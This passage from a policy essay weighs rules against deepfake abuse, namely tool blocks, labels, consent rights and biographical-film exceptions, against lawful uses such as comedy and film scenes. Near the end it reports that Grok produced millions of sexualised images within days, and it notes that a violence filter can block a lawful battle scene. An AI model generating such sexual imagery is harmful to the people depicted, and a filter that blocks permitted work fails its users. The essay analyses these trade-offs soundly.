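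Counting the film with the dead performer changes the totals but not how the rules rank on lawful uses. If the film is an abuse, every rule except the block misses one more abuse, and if it is lawful, the block stops one more lawful use. A narrower exception, limited to biographical films as in the federal replica bill, would let the performer's family stop the film.

"Caught" means only that the conduct breaks the rule. If the abusers use an open-weight model with no block, the first rule misses all four abuses and still stops two lawful uses. The other rules work only if someone finds the abuser, which often happens after the victim has lost the money or the election is over. A consent rule, for example, may give a teenager a right to sue a classmate she can't identify. The best argument for restricting tools is that a working block prevents the harm.

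Allowed uses can still face obstacles. The comedian may have to put a label over the joke, and a small producer may need a lawyer to confirm that the exception applies. A violence filter might block the battle scene even though none of the four rules forbids it.

The score also depends on which cases are included. Adding five more film scenes would make the block look worse, and adding five more kinds of sexual abuse would make the label duty look worse. The table also counts each case once, regardless of how often it occurs, although Grok produced millions of sexualised images within days and studios rarely cast dead actors.
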